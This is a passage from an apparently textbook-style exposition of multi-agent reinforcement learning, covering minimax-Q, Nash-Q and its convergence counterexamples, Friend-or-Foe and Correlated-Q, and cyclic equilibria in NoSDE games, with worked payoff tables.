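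Deep learners make the same mistakes in the climbing and penalty games. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) turned both games into 25-round tests. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), the baseline methods earned 6 to 7 per round in the climbing game and 2 per round in the penalty game with k at −25 or lower. A method that gives less weight to bad outcomes, because the partner's exploration may have caused them, earned 11 per round in the climbing game and 10 in the penalty game.

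Measuring exploitability would not reveal the problem. Outside zero-sum games, researchers often report NashConv, the sum of what each agent could gain by switching to a best response. NashConv is zero at all three equilibria of the penalty game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 4 when both players cooperate and earn 3 each, and 0 when both defect and earn 1 each.

### Whether equilibrium is the right target

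In 2001 Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two criteria for a multi-agent learning algorithm. Rationality requires that if the other agents' policies settle, the learner settles on a best response to them. Convergence requires that the learner's policy always settles, at least against a stated class of other learners. A player who always tosses a fair coin in matching pennies meets the convergence criterion but not rationality. Against an opponent who shows heads 70 per cent of the time, it earns 0 on average, when a best response would earn 0.4. Q-learning is rational, since it finds a best response to any fixed opponent, but it can fail to settle against another learner. If every agent's algorithm meets both criteria, their policies settle on best responses to one another, so self-play ends in a Nash equilibrium.

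Shoham, Powers and Grenager objected that this standard doesn't account for the extended game the agents are playing. Two players who defect in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma satisfy both criteria and earn 1 each per round. If they can remember past moves and γ is at least 0.5, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever is also an equilibrium, and it earns them 3 each per round. They also objected to algorithms that compute equilibria as they learn. An equilibrium gives agents a reason to stop changing their policies, but no guidance on what to do before they reach it, and when there are several, the agents need an outside way to choose the same one.

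"If Multi-Agent Learning Is the Answer, What Is the Question?" argues that researchers should first settle which problem they are solving. One problem is to describe how people learn alongside others. Another is to give a team of agents learning rules that lead to a good joint policy. Here the designer controls every agent and none can deviate, so equilibrium has no special role, and the learners in the climbing game have earned 7 when they could have earned 11. A third is to find learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another. In the paper's view, the best problem for AI is a fourth, finding the learning rule that does best against a specified class of other agents.

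The objection is weaker in two-player zero-sum games, where Shoham, Powers and Grenager considered the existing results unproblematic. An equilibrium policy in these games earns at least the minimax value against any opponent, so a designer who doesn't know whom the agent will face has good reason to want one.

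## Minimax-Q and two-player zero-sum games

The convergence proof for a single Q-learner fails when other agents are also learning, because the learner's rewards and transitions depend on their changing policies. Littman's minimax-Q avoids this problem in two-player zero-sum games by changing Q-learning in two ways. It learns a value for each combination of its own and its opponent's actions in a state, and it values each state by the highest expected return it can guarantee from there against any opponent.

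### The algorithm

The learner keeps a table Q(s, a, o) with an entry for each combination of state s, its own action a and the opponent's action o. It also keeps a value V(s) and a policy π(a | s) for each state. In Littman's version, every Q and V starts at 1, the policy starts uniformly random, and the step size α starts at 1.

1. In state s, the learner draws an action a from its policy, or occasionally picks one at random to explore.
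2. It observes the opponent's action o, its own reward r and the next state s′.
3. It corrects one entry: Q(s, a, o) ← Q(s, a, o) + α · [ r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a, o) ].
4. It solves the stage game at s, storing the best policy as π and the value of that policy as V(s).
5. It lowers α slightly.

The value in the fourth step is the minimax value of the stage game:

V(s) = max min Σ π(a) · Q(s, a, o)

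The sum is over the learner's actions a, the minimum is over the opponent's actions o, and the maximum is over the learner's possible probability distributions π. Ordinary Q-learning takes a maximum over actions instead.

Finding the best π is a linear program, a problem of maximising one quantity under constraints that are all linear. The learner looks for the largest v such that π earns at least v against every action of the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors there are three such constraints:

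π(paper) − π(scissors) ≥ v (against rock)

π(scissors) − π(rock) ≥ v (against paper)

π(rock) − π(paper) ≥ v (against scissors)

The left-hand sides add up to 0, so v cannot exceed 0. When v = 0, paper must be at least as likely as scissors, scissors at least as likely as rock, and rock at least as likely as paper, so all three are equally likely.

Uther and Veloso (2003), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give a stage game with less symmetry. The entries are the learner's Q-values.

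| | Opponent: X | Opponent: Y | Opponent: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner: A | 500 | 150 | 375 |
| Learner: B | 175 | 450 | 200 |

If the learner plays B with probability p, its expected payoff is 500 − 325p against X, 150 + 300p against Y and 375 − 175p against Z. When p is small, Y is the opponent's best reply, and the learner's worst case improves as p grows. Z becomes an equally good reply when 150 + 300p = 375 − 175p, at p ≈ 0.47, and beyond that point the worst case gets worse as p grows. So the learner should play A 53 per cent of the time and B 47 per cent, which guarantees an average of 292. Always playing A guarantees only 150, and always playing B only 175.

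Suppose the learner reaches this state from another one and receives no reward on the way, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The target for the entry it just used is 0.9 × 292 ≈ 263, so an entry of 200 would rise to about 206.

### Why the proof survives

The target depends on the reward r(s, a, o) and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, o), which are rules of the game and don't change with the opponent's policy. That policy affects only which entries the learner updates and how often, so the drift δ that breaks the convergence argument for an independent learner is zero.

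The proof also requires that a payoff table's minimax value, like the maximum, change by no more than the largest change in any entry. Shreyas and Vijesh (2024) state this property in *A Multi-Step Minimax Q-Learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*. Suppose the best policy for one table guarantees a payoff of v, and no entry of a second table differs from the matching entry of the first by more than d. On the second table, the same policy still guarantees at least v − d, because its payoff against each opposing action is an average of entries, none of which has fallen by more than d. The second table's value is therefore at least v − d, and the same argument with the tables swapped shows that it is at most v + d. In the example above, lowering the 450 to 440 lowers the value from about 292.1 to 290.3.

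The rest of the single-agent contraction argument carries over, so one round of updates shrinks the distance between any two tables to at most γ times its previous value.

A tiny correction to the Q-values can still make the learner switch abruptly to a different policy, as it can with an independent learner. But the state's value changes only slightly, and the update uses that value. If the opponent also runs minimax-Q, its targets depend on its own stage-game values, so both tables converge.

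In 1994 Littman had no proof that minimax-Q converges. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), he recalls being unable to find one, "although it sure seemed like it should" converge. Littman and Szepesvári (1996) proved it in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*. They showed that Q-learning still converges when its maximum is replaced by any summary of the Q-values that is a non-expansion, meaning that it never changes by more than the largest change in the values it summarises. The minimum, mean, median and minimax are non-expansions, but a Boltzmann-weighted average, which weights each value by its exponential, is not. The other conditions for convergence are much like those for a single learner, except that the players must try every joint action in every state infinitely often. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent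 Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the opponent need not converge, as long as it keeps trying all its actions.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that, when a game's rules are known in advance, repeatedly solving the stage games and updating the state values finds the solution. Faster methods can fail even in this setting. One from 1969 computes both players' stage-game policies, calculates exactly what that pair of policies would earn, and repeats. Each such round improves the policy in a single-agent problem, but in a game it may improve one player's policy and undo the other's progress, and the method can loop forever among poor policies. A 1991 repair came with a proof of convergence, but *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) gives small games in which the repaired method also fails, and lists the 1991 proof among several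 incorrect ones in the literature.

The theorem for minimax-Q gives no bound on how long learning takes. *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) noted that researchers had not yet studied this thoroughly. In the retrospective, Littman prefers the guarantee of a later algorithm, R-Max, which estimates the game's rules and assumes the highest possible reward wherever it has too little experience. This leads it to explore unfamiliar situations, and its play is near-optimal in all but a polynomial number of steps.

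### The soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on the grid soccer game, in which the two players' moves take effect in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets the ball. The best defence is therefore to stand where the attacker wants to go, so an attacker whose next move is predictable will never get past a good defender. A goal scores one point and resets the board. The discount factor was 0.9.

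Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. In each pair, one policy trained against a random player and the other against a learner of its own kind. Littman then froze all four and tested each against the random player, a hand-built player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a challenger, which was a new Q-learner trained for a million steps to beat that policy. The table shows the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

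| Policy | Against random player | Against hand-built player | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The four policies have nearly the same scores in the first column and differ more in the second, but partly by chance. Littman found that the Q-learning policy with 76.3 per cent had happened on a defence that was perfect against this hand-built player, while the one with 26.1 per cent had settled on an unsuitable strategy. A slightly different hand-built player could have reversed the two results.

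The challenger test estimates exploitability, since Q-learning can find a best response to a frozen policy. Soccer is a fair game, so an equilibrium policy would break even against the strongest challenger. The minimax policies won only 35.0 and 37.5 per cent of their games, so they had not finished learning. The game has 760 states and 25 joint actions, so a million steps average about 53 visits per table entry, and many entries will have had far fewer. Littman also multiplied the step size by a constant factor just below 1 at every step. Step sizes that shrink this way have a finite sum, so the later convergence theorem would not apply however long the training ran.

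Neither Q-learning policy ever scored against its challenger, although one of them beat the hand-built player three times out of four. Both policies were deterministic, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence, which each challenger had a million steps to find. A win rate against a fixed opponent measures how well a policy suits that opponent's habits, so finding the policy's worst case requires an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

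The zeros exaggerate the difference in one respect, because the percentages leave out draws. In the tests, each step had a 10 per cent chance of ending the game in a draw, to imitate the discount factor. Over 100,000 steps, the minimax policy with 37.5 per cent won about 1,650 games and lost 2,750, a deficit of 1,100. The Q-learner trained against another Q-learner won none but lost only 1,200, because its defence held up well. The Q-learner trained against the random player lost 5,500. By goal difference, the Q-learner trained against another Q-learner was therefore about as hard to exploit as the minimax policies.

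Uther and Veloso questioned freezing the policies. They let Q-learning and minimax-Q play each other for 100,000 games on a larger, hexagonal soccer pitch, with both still learning. Q-learning improved much faster, and minimax-Q never quite caught up. A Q-learner that keeps updating changes its policy often enough that its moves over time resemble a random mixture, so it has less need for an explicitly random policy. Littman had argued in 1994 that a devious opponent could lead such a learner into a bad policy and then exploit it. The retrospective accepts that continual learning has its place but argues that it is also reasonable to want training to end in a good, fixed policy.

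### Costs and limits

A minimax-Q learner must see its opponent's actions. Independent learners don't need to, and some of them also have guarantees in zero-sum games. Including the opponent's actions multiplies the size of the Q-table by the number of those actions, from 3,800 entries to 19,000 in the soccer game. The learner also solves a linear program at every step. Littman suggested that approximate solutions might be good enough, and the contraction supports this. If each stage-game value is off by at most ε, the resulting error in the Q-values settles at no more than γε / (1 − γ), or 9ε at γ = 0.9.

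Exploration is harder than for a single agent because the learner chooses only half of each joint action. A strong opponent may never make certain moves, so the learner never discovers their value. A random opponent tries every move but spends much of its time in positions that matter little in serious play. Littman writes in the retrospective that an uncooperative training opponent can confine minimax-Q to a small part of the game, and that it may then play very badly when tested in other parts.

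Uther and Veloso found another problem with starting the Q-table at zero. If the learner scores by luck, the entry for that joint action rises, but the state's value stays at zero until the opponent has tried all its other moves and failed to stop the goal. They eased this problem by treating each untried entry as having the lowest value already recorded for the same learner action.

The theorem also requires the values to be stored in a table. With a neural network, correcting the value of one joint action changes the values of others, and the contraction no longer guarantees that the errors shrink. The 2023 finite-time analysis mentions a deep-network extension of minimax-Q that has an error bound.

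Minimax-Q learns the equilibrium policy whichever opponent it faces, so it does not exploit weak ones. In *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Bowling and Veloso (2001) found that none of the existing algorithms they examined was both rational and convergent, and minimax-Q is not rational. Uther and Veloso's opponent-modelling Q-learning learns the same table but responds to how the opponent has played. It can exploit an opponent's mistakes, but it lacks the security of the minimax policy.

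### Games with alternating moves

In chess, Go and backgammon the players take turns, so minimax-Q does not need to solve a linear program. Only one player acts in each state, so the value of a state is the maximum of its Q-values when the learner moves and the minimum when the opponent does. The maximum and minimum are both non-expansions, so Littman and Szepesvári's theorem covers this case too.

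When players take turns and can see the full state of the game, some deterministic policy is always optimal. If the row player in matching pennies has to show its coin first, the column player wins every round, even if the row player tosses the coin to choose a side. The soccer results therefore do not carry over directly to board games, where a deterministic policy need not have a counter-strategy that always beats it. A trained program may still be far from the optimal policy, as successful attacks on Go programs have shown.

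### More than two players, or rewards that are not opposed

The minimax value is a sensible update target because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value. Each player's strategy from one equilibrium is also a best response to the opponent's strategy from any other equilibrium, so two minimax-Q learners never need to agree on which equilibrium to play. The left–right game, by contrast, has equilibria worth 10 and 5, so the update has no single value to use for such a stage game. Littman had planned to address general-sum games soon after the 1994 paper, but 25 years later the retrospective concluded that it was "not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved".

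## Nash-Q and the assumptions behind its convergence proof

To extend minimax-Q to general-sum games, Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using the payoffs at one Nash equilibrium of each stage game. They developed the resulting algorithm, Nash-Q, further in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003). After the agents take the joint action a in state s and arrive in s′, the entry for agent i changes as follows:

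Q_i(s, a) ← Q_i(s, a) + α · [ r_i + γ · Nash_i(s′) − Q_i(s, a) ]

Here r_i is agent i's reward, and Nash_i(s′) is agent i's average payoff at a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at s′. Suppose the current Q-values at s′ are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, whose only equilibrium is for both players to defect and earn 1 each. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and no reward for either agent on the transition to s′, both targets are 0.9, and a Q-value of 0.5 rises to 0.54.

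An agent cannot find a Nash equilibrium from its own payoffs alone. In Nash-Q, each agent therefore keeps a table of Q-values for every agent and updates all of them by observing everyone's actions and rewards. With ten agents and five actions each, each agent's tables have about 98 million entries per state.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium payoff is its minimax value, so Nash-Q reduces to minimax-Q. With a single agent, Nash-Q reduces to ordinary Q-learning.

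### Global optima and saddle points

Hu and Wellman's convergence proof reuses the contraction argument, which works if an equilibrium payoff never changes by more than the largest change in the Q-values. This condition holds for two special kinds of equilibrium.

A global optimum is a joint policy that gives every agent the highest payoff it could get in that stage game. Left–left in the left–right game is an example. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium at which no agent would lose if the others changed their policies. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a saddle point, because a defector earns 5 instead of 1 if the other player starts to cooperate. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is also a saddle point, because an opponent who abandons its equilibrium policy cannot gain, and the other player wins whatever it loses.

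At a global optimum, an agent's payoff is the largest entry in its own table. At a saddle point, the agent's policy guarantees its payoff whatever the others do, and the others' policies stop it from earning more, so its payoff is its minimax value. The maximum and the minimax are both non-expansions. The value to use is also unambiguous, because all global optima of a stage game have the same value, and so do all saddle points. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) notes this in its own convergence proof.

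The 1998 proof assumed that every stage game had an equilibrium that was either a global optimum or a saddle point, and the type could differ between stage games.

### Bowling's counterexample

Bowling (2000) showed in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that this mixture breaks the contraction. In the counterexample, two players start in a state where they have nothing to decide and receive no reward, then move to a second state, play the game below once, and finish. Here e is small and positive.

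| | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| Row: C | 1, 1 | 1 − 2e, 1 + e |
| Row: D | 1 + e, 1 − 2e | 1 − e, 1 − e |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. D always earns more than C, so D–D is the only equilibrium. It is a saddle point that gives each player 1 − e, so the correct Q-value in the starting state is γ(1 − e).

Suppose that, partway through learning, the players' Q-values for the second state are these:

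| | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| Row: C | 1 + e, 1 + e | 1 − e, 1 |
| Row: D | 1, 1 − e | 1 − 2e, 1 − 2e |

Every entry is off by exactly e. Now C always earns more than D, so C–C is the only equilibrium, and it is a global optimum worth 1 + e. Let the current Q-value in the starting state be γ, which is also within e of the correct value. The next update moves it towards γ(1 + e), which is 2γe from the correct value. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the target is 0.99 and the correct value is 0.81, so tables that were wrong by at most 0.1 produce an error of 0.18. A contraction would have kept the error to 0.09. The target's error exceeds e whenever γ is above one half.

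The original proof covered the cases where the correct stage game has a global optimum or the current stage game has a saddle point. It did not cover the combination in the example, where the correct stage game has a saddle point and the current one has a global optimum. The update then compares a maximum with a minimax value, and these can be far apart even though each changes gradually when the table changes.

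Other payoffs make the jump much larger. Suppose both players earn 3 at C–C and 1 at D–D, and when they differ, the player choosing D earns 3.01 and the other earns 0.99. D–D is then the only equilibrium, worth 1 to each player. If the 3 and the 0.99 rise by 0.01 and the 3.01 and the 1 fall by 0.01, C–C becomes the only equilibrium, worth 3.01. Changing each payoff by 0.01 therefore changes the equilibrium payoff by 2.01. Better rules for choosing between equilibria cannot prevent this, because each table has only one.

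Bowling's example refutes the lemma, but Nash-Q would still converge in that particular game. The second state is the last one, so its Q-values approach the true rewards whatever the players believe about equilibria, and the starting state's value then converges too. The problem arises in games where states lead back to one another, because an inflated value can then feed back into the state that produced it.

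### The repaired assumption

Bowling repaired the lemma by ruling out the missed case. In the 2003 version of the theorem, Nash-Q converges with probability 1 if the agents try every joint action in every state infinitely often, the step sizes shrink as in single-agent Q-learning, and one of the following holds:

- every stage game that arises during learning has a global optimum, and the agents always use its payoffs in their updates; or
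- every stage game that arises during learning has a saddle point, and the agents always use its payoffs in their updates.

The stage games formed by the final, correct Q-values must have the same property. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024), which applies Nash-Q to games between large populations, still makes this assumption and calls it classical.

Very few games satisfy this assumption. In a two-by-two stage game whose payoffs are independent random numbers, a global optimum (a cell that is best for both players) exists with probability 1/4, and a saddle point exists with probability 1/9. If the game has ten such states, the chance that all of them have a global optimum is about one in a million, and the chance that all have a saddle point is about one in 3.5 billion. Those odds are for a single set of tables, but the assumption must hold at every step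 of learning.

Common-payoff games and two-player zero-sum games satisfy the proof's condition on stage games if the agents start from suitable Q-tables. When all agents receive the same rewards and start from the same values, their tables stay identical, so the largest entry is a global optimum. When two players have opposite rewards and their tables start as exact negatives of each other, the tables stay that way, so every equilibrium is a saddle point. But simpler methods work in these games, and Nash-Q was meant for games between these two extremes.

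No one can check the assumption in advance either, because it concerns the tables that the agents will pass through, which depend on the random course of training. A table that satisfies it can turn into one that doesn't. This can happen in the earlier game, where left–left pays 1 and √2, right–right pays √2 and 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. If the agents start with tables of zeros and α = 0.1 and first try left–left, its entries rise to 0.1 and 0.14, and left–left is a global optimum. If they then try right–right, its entries rise to 0.14 and 0.1. After these two updates there is no global optimum, because the row player does best at right–right and the column player at left–left. There is also no saddle point, because at either matching equilibrium a player would lose if the other changed its choice.

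Bowling concluded that these limitations prevent a real guarantee of convergence. The designer can control the conditions on exploration and step sizes, but the condition on stage games requires knowing the Q-values that the algorithm is supposed to find.

### The grid games

The assumption is sufficient for convergence, but Hu and Wellman's experiments suggest that it is not necessary. They tested Nash-Q on a three-by-three grid, with two agents starting in the bottom corners. An agent earns a reward for reaching its goal, and if both try to enter the same square, they bounce back. In one game, each agent's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite its start. In the other, both agents have the same goal, the middle square of the top row. In this second game, the route straight up from either starting corner is blocked half the time, and the clear route through the bottom middle square has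 room for only one agent.

The stage games that arose during learning violated the assumption in both games. In the game with separate goals, all the equilibria give the same Q-values. Rawat's (2026) *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* reports that Nash-Q converged there in every trial, compared with 20 per cent of trials for independent Q-learning. In the game with the shared goal, either agent can be the one to take the clear route, and there are three different sets of equilibrium Q-values. The survey reports that Nash-Q converged there in 68 to 90 per cent of trials.

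Hu and Wellman also found that both agents did better when just one of them used Nash-Q than when both used single-agent Q-learning. These results come from two small grids, so they cannot show how often Nash-Q would succeed without the assumption, and random games give a better idea of that.

### Choosing the same equilibrium

In the shared-goal game, Nash-Q agents can assume different equilibria because each computes the equilibrium by itself. In the game that pays 1 and √2, the row player may assume right–right while the column player assumes left–left. Both then update towards a payoff of about 1.41, which no joint policy could give them both. When they act on their assumptions, the row player goes right, the column player goes left, and they earn nothing. The 1998 paper had already acknowledged this difficulty. Its abstract recommended the algorithm for games with a unique Nash equilibrium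 and proposed combining it with other learning techniques for other games.

*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) avoids computing Nash equilibria. A designer tells the agent in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe. Against a foe, the agent uses the minimax value, as in minimax-Q. With a friend, it uses the largest entry in its own Q-table, assuming the friend will help it reach that outcome. The agent needs only its own table, and because the rule never switches during learning, the updates always contract and the Q-values converge. Nash-Q uses the same two values under the repaired assumption.

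The Q-values may still converge to useless values if the friend-or-foe label is wrong. Two prisoner's-dilemma players who treat each other as friends each value the game at 5, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, so both defect and each earns 1. Players with correct labels can still fail to coordinate. In the left–right game, two friends both value matching at 10, but one may play left and the other right.

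Correlated-Q, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall published in 2003, uses the payoffs at a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, in which the agents follow a mediator's instructions. The agents can find one by linear programming, whereas computing a Nash equilibrium is hard in general. There are usually many correlated equilibria, so Greenwald and Hall offer several rules for choosing one. The utilitarian rule picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the egalitarian rule favours the worst-off agent, and the dictatorial rule favours one particular agent. In the left–right game, the utilitarian rule excludes the coin-tossing equilibrium but leaves a tie between left–left and right–right, and the agents need a convention or a shared signal to break it.

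If all agents use the same rule to select an equilibrium, their targets stay consistent with one another. The update still isn't a contraction, because a small change in the Q-values can move the selected equilibrium to a different cell. Rawat notes that Correlated-Q's convergence proof needs conditions like those of Nash-Q.

### Q-values that do not determine a policy

All these methods assume that an agent with the correct Q-values can work out an equilibrium policy from them. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, proved that this is false in general. Their example has two players, two states and deterministic transitions. Player 1 acts only in state 1 and player 2 only in state 2. The acting player can keep play in the current state or move it to the other one.

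| | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1: player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2: player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2: player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The discount factor is 3/4, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4. Suppose player 2 always keeps. Player 1 can earn 4 by keeping. If it sends instead, it reaches state 2 and earns 3 at every step after that, which is worth 0.75 × 12 = 9, so player 1 sends. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 does better by sending play back (worth about 5.1) than by keeping (worth 4). Once player 2 always sends, player 1 earns nothing by sending, so it prefers to keep. And if player 1 always keeps, player 2 will never get play back after sending it away, so it prefers to keep, and the cycle repeats.

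The game therefore has no equilibrium in deterministic policies that depend only on the state. Zinkevich and colleagues call this class of games NoSDE (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". Unlike players in zero-sum games with alternating moves, these two must randomise to reach a stationary equilibrium, even though they take turns and neither has private information.

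Every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which each player uses the same probabilities whenever it is in the same state. To find it, note that each player randomises only if its two actions are equally good. Keeping forever is worth 4 to player 1, so sending must also be worth 4, and state 2 must be worth 4 / 0.75 ≈ 5.33 to player 1. If player 2 keeps, player 1 gets 3 now and 0.75 × 5.33 = 4 later, a total of 7. If player 2 sends, player 1 gets 0.75 × 4 = 3. So if player 2 sends with probability q:

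3q + 7(1 − q) = 5.33, which gives q = 5/12

By the same reasoning, state 1 must be worth 5.33 to player 2. It is worth 6 if player 1 sends and 4 if player 1 keeps, so player 1 sends with probability 2/3.

The equilibrium Q-values are then:

| | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| State 1: player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| State 1: player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| State 2: player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
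| State 2: player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

In each state, the player who acts has a Q-value of 4 for both actions. Every mixture of the two actions is therefore an equilibrium of the stage game, so the Q-values do not determine the probabilities 5/12 and 2/3. In matching pennies, the stage game does determine the probabilities, because both players act in the same state and each player's mixture must make the other indifferent.

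The equilibrium Q-values of a NoSDE game do not identify its equilibrium policy, even indirectly. Zinkevich and colleagues' main theorem shows that for every NoSDE game, there is another with different rewards that has exactly the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium policy. In the example, raising two of player 1's rewards by 0.25 is enough. Player 1 then receives a reward of 0.25 for sending from state 1 and 3.25 when player 2 keeps. If player 2 now sends with probability 1/2, state 2 is worth 5 to player 1. Sending from state 1 is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 5 = 4, and player 2's keeping is worth 3.25 + 0.75 × 5 = 7, as before. All eight Q-values are unchanged, but player 2's equilibrium probability of sending has moved from 5/12 to 1/2.

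Any method that derives its policy from the Q-values alone must return the same policy for both games, so it must be wrong in at least one. Bowling's counterexample involved errors in the Q-tables, but this failure occurs even when every entry is exact. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that also storing the state values might avoid the problem, though they knew of no existing algorithm that did so. In the example, if the stored value of state 2 were 5.33 rather than 5, an algorithm could infer how player 2 weights the outcomes worth 3 and 7 to player 1.

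Friend-or-Foe-Q converges in these games to deterministic policies, which cannot be the equilibrium. If both players expect a friend, both send, and player 1 earns nothing but could earn 4 by keeping. If both expect a foe, both keep, and player 1 earns 4 but could earn 9 by sending.

### Cycles that are equilibria

Zinkevich and colleagues studied value iteration, which performs the same updates as Nash-Q or Correlated-Q but knows the rules of the game and updates every state in each round. Any failure to converge therefore comes from the updates, not from noise or exploration. They proved that in the two-state game, starting from values of zero, no equilibrium-selection rule makes value iteration converge to the stationary equilibrium's values. With the utilitarian rule, it fails in every NoSDE game from any starting values.

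In the first round both players prefer to keep, which gives each of them 1. This makes state 2 worth 3 to player 1. In the second round sending is therefore worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, more than the 1.75 for keeping, so player 1 switches to sending. In the third round player 2 also switches to sending, and in the fourth player 1 goes back to keeping. From the second round on, the preferred actions repeat every five rounds and never settle.

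The last policy that value iteration produces is therefore no use as a stationary policy. But the whole sequence is a solution of another kind. A cyclic policy is a finite list of stationary policies that the players use one after another before starting the list again. It is a cyclic equilibrium if, at every point in the list, no player can gain by deviating from its part. Value iteration works backwards from the future, so the players must use its policies in reverse order. In the two-state game this gives:

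| Step of the cycle | Player 1, if in state 1 | Player 2, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | keep |
| 2 | keep | keep |
| 3 | keep | send |
| 4 | send | send |
| 5 | send | keep |

Play soon settles into a five-step cycle. Player 1 sends at step 4, and player 2 keeps for the next three steps and then sends play back in time for the next step 4. Over the cycle, player 1 earns 0, 3, 3, 3 and 0, and player 2 earns 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Player 1 averages 1.8 per step and player 2 averages 1.2, compared with about 1.2 and 1.1 in the stationary equilibrium, so both do better in the long run. Player 2 sends play back because it will earn 3 on the next step.

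Unlike strategies such as tit-for-tat, the cycle doesn't respond to what the players have done. The players all need to know which step the cycle has reached, and independent learners have no shared clock. With a correlated-equilibrium rule, the players also need a mediator to draw their joint actions at each step. Cycles among learners that follow gradients aren't guaranteed to be equilibria, since a learner may have a better response at every point of the cycle.

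Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration with the utilitarian rule reaches an exact cyclic equilibrium in every NoSDE game after finitely many rounds. For other Markov games, they showed that if the state values at the end of training differ by at most d from those k rounds earlier, the last k policies form a cycle from which no player can gain more than dγ / (1 − γ^k) by deviating. For a cycle of five at γ = 0.75, a difference of 0.01 limits the gain to about 0.01. Because the values are bounded, two sets of them must eventually be close, so value iteration always reaches an approximate cycle. Zinkevich and colleagues left open how many rounds this takes and how long the cycle is.

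They then tested random games with γ = 0.75 and rewards drawn from the integers 0 to 99. In turn-taking games with two to five states and up to ten actions, value iteration usually found a stationary equilibrium. Of the games where it didn't, 48 per cent had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that value iteration missed. Value iteration converged to a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99 per cent of the games.

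Stationary equilibria were much harder to find when both players chose actions at the same time in every state. The researchers tried eight methods on each game: Friend, Foe, a Nash rule and five correlated-equilibrium rules. The share of games solved by at least one method fell as the number of states grew. In the largest games, with ten states and three actions per player, all eight failed to converge to a stationary equilibrium in 26 per cent of cases, even though every such game has a stationary Nash equilibrium. The utilitarian rule alone reached a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99 per cent of the time.

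Value iteration on random games of this size is an easier test than training, because it needs no exploration or estimation. A Nash-Q learner faces the same failures with added noise. But random rewards lack the structure of a designed task, so 26 per cent is not an estimate of how often Nash-Q would fail in practice.

### Games that end after a fixed number of steps

More recent theory avoids the problem by studying games that end after H steps and letting policies depend on how many steps remain. The agents can then solve the last step first, because nothing follows it, and work backwards. Each step uses only values already found for later steps, so errors cannot feed back and grow, and no contraction is needed. In the two-state game, the first round of value iteration gives the best choices with one step left, the second round gives those with two steps left, and so on. The alternating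 preferences that prevented convergence are therefore correct when the game has a fixed end.

Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo (2023), in *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation*, analyse a version of Nash-Q in this setting that does not need global optima or saddle points. The algorithm adds a bonus to the Q-values of situations the agents have rarely tried, so that they explore. It covers games with too many states for a table, provided that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. They measure the error in each episode as the most that any agent could have gained by switching to a best response. Over K episodes, the total error grows roughly as √K, so the average approaches zero. Reaching an average of ε takes on the order of d³H⁵/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode. With ten features, ten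 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 10 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee applies to the average over training, so the policies need not settle on one equilibrium. The agents also still have to solve a stage game for a Nash equilibrium at every step.

Nash-Q is still used in practice. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) apply it, alongside independent learners, to eight general-sum games in which each agent has a goal such as reaching a target without a collision. Their convergence guarantee for the tabular version is still conditional, so after training they freeze the policies and search for a deviation that would benefit one of the agents. If the best one found gains more than a set tolerance, they train once more and repeat the search. The search has a limited budget,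 so it can miss a profitable deviation, but it doesn't depend on any property of the stage games.

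## Cycles and chaos among simultaneous learners

Two learners can circle an equilibrium indefinitely even when both know their payoffs exactly and nothing is random. In the smallest example, one player picks a number x to minimize the product x · y, and the other picks a number y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Matching pennies has the same structure. If the row player shows heads with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is also a product of one number from each player.

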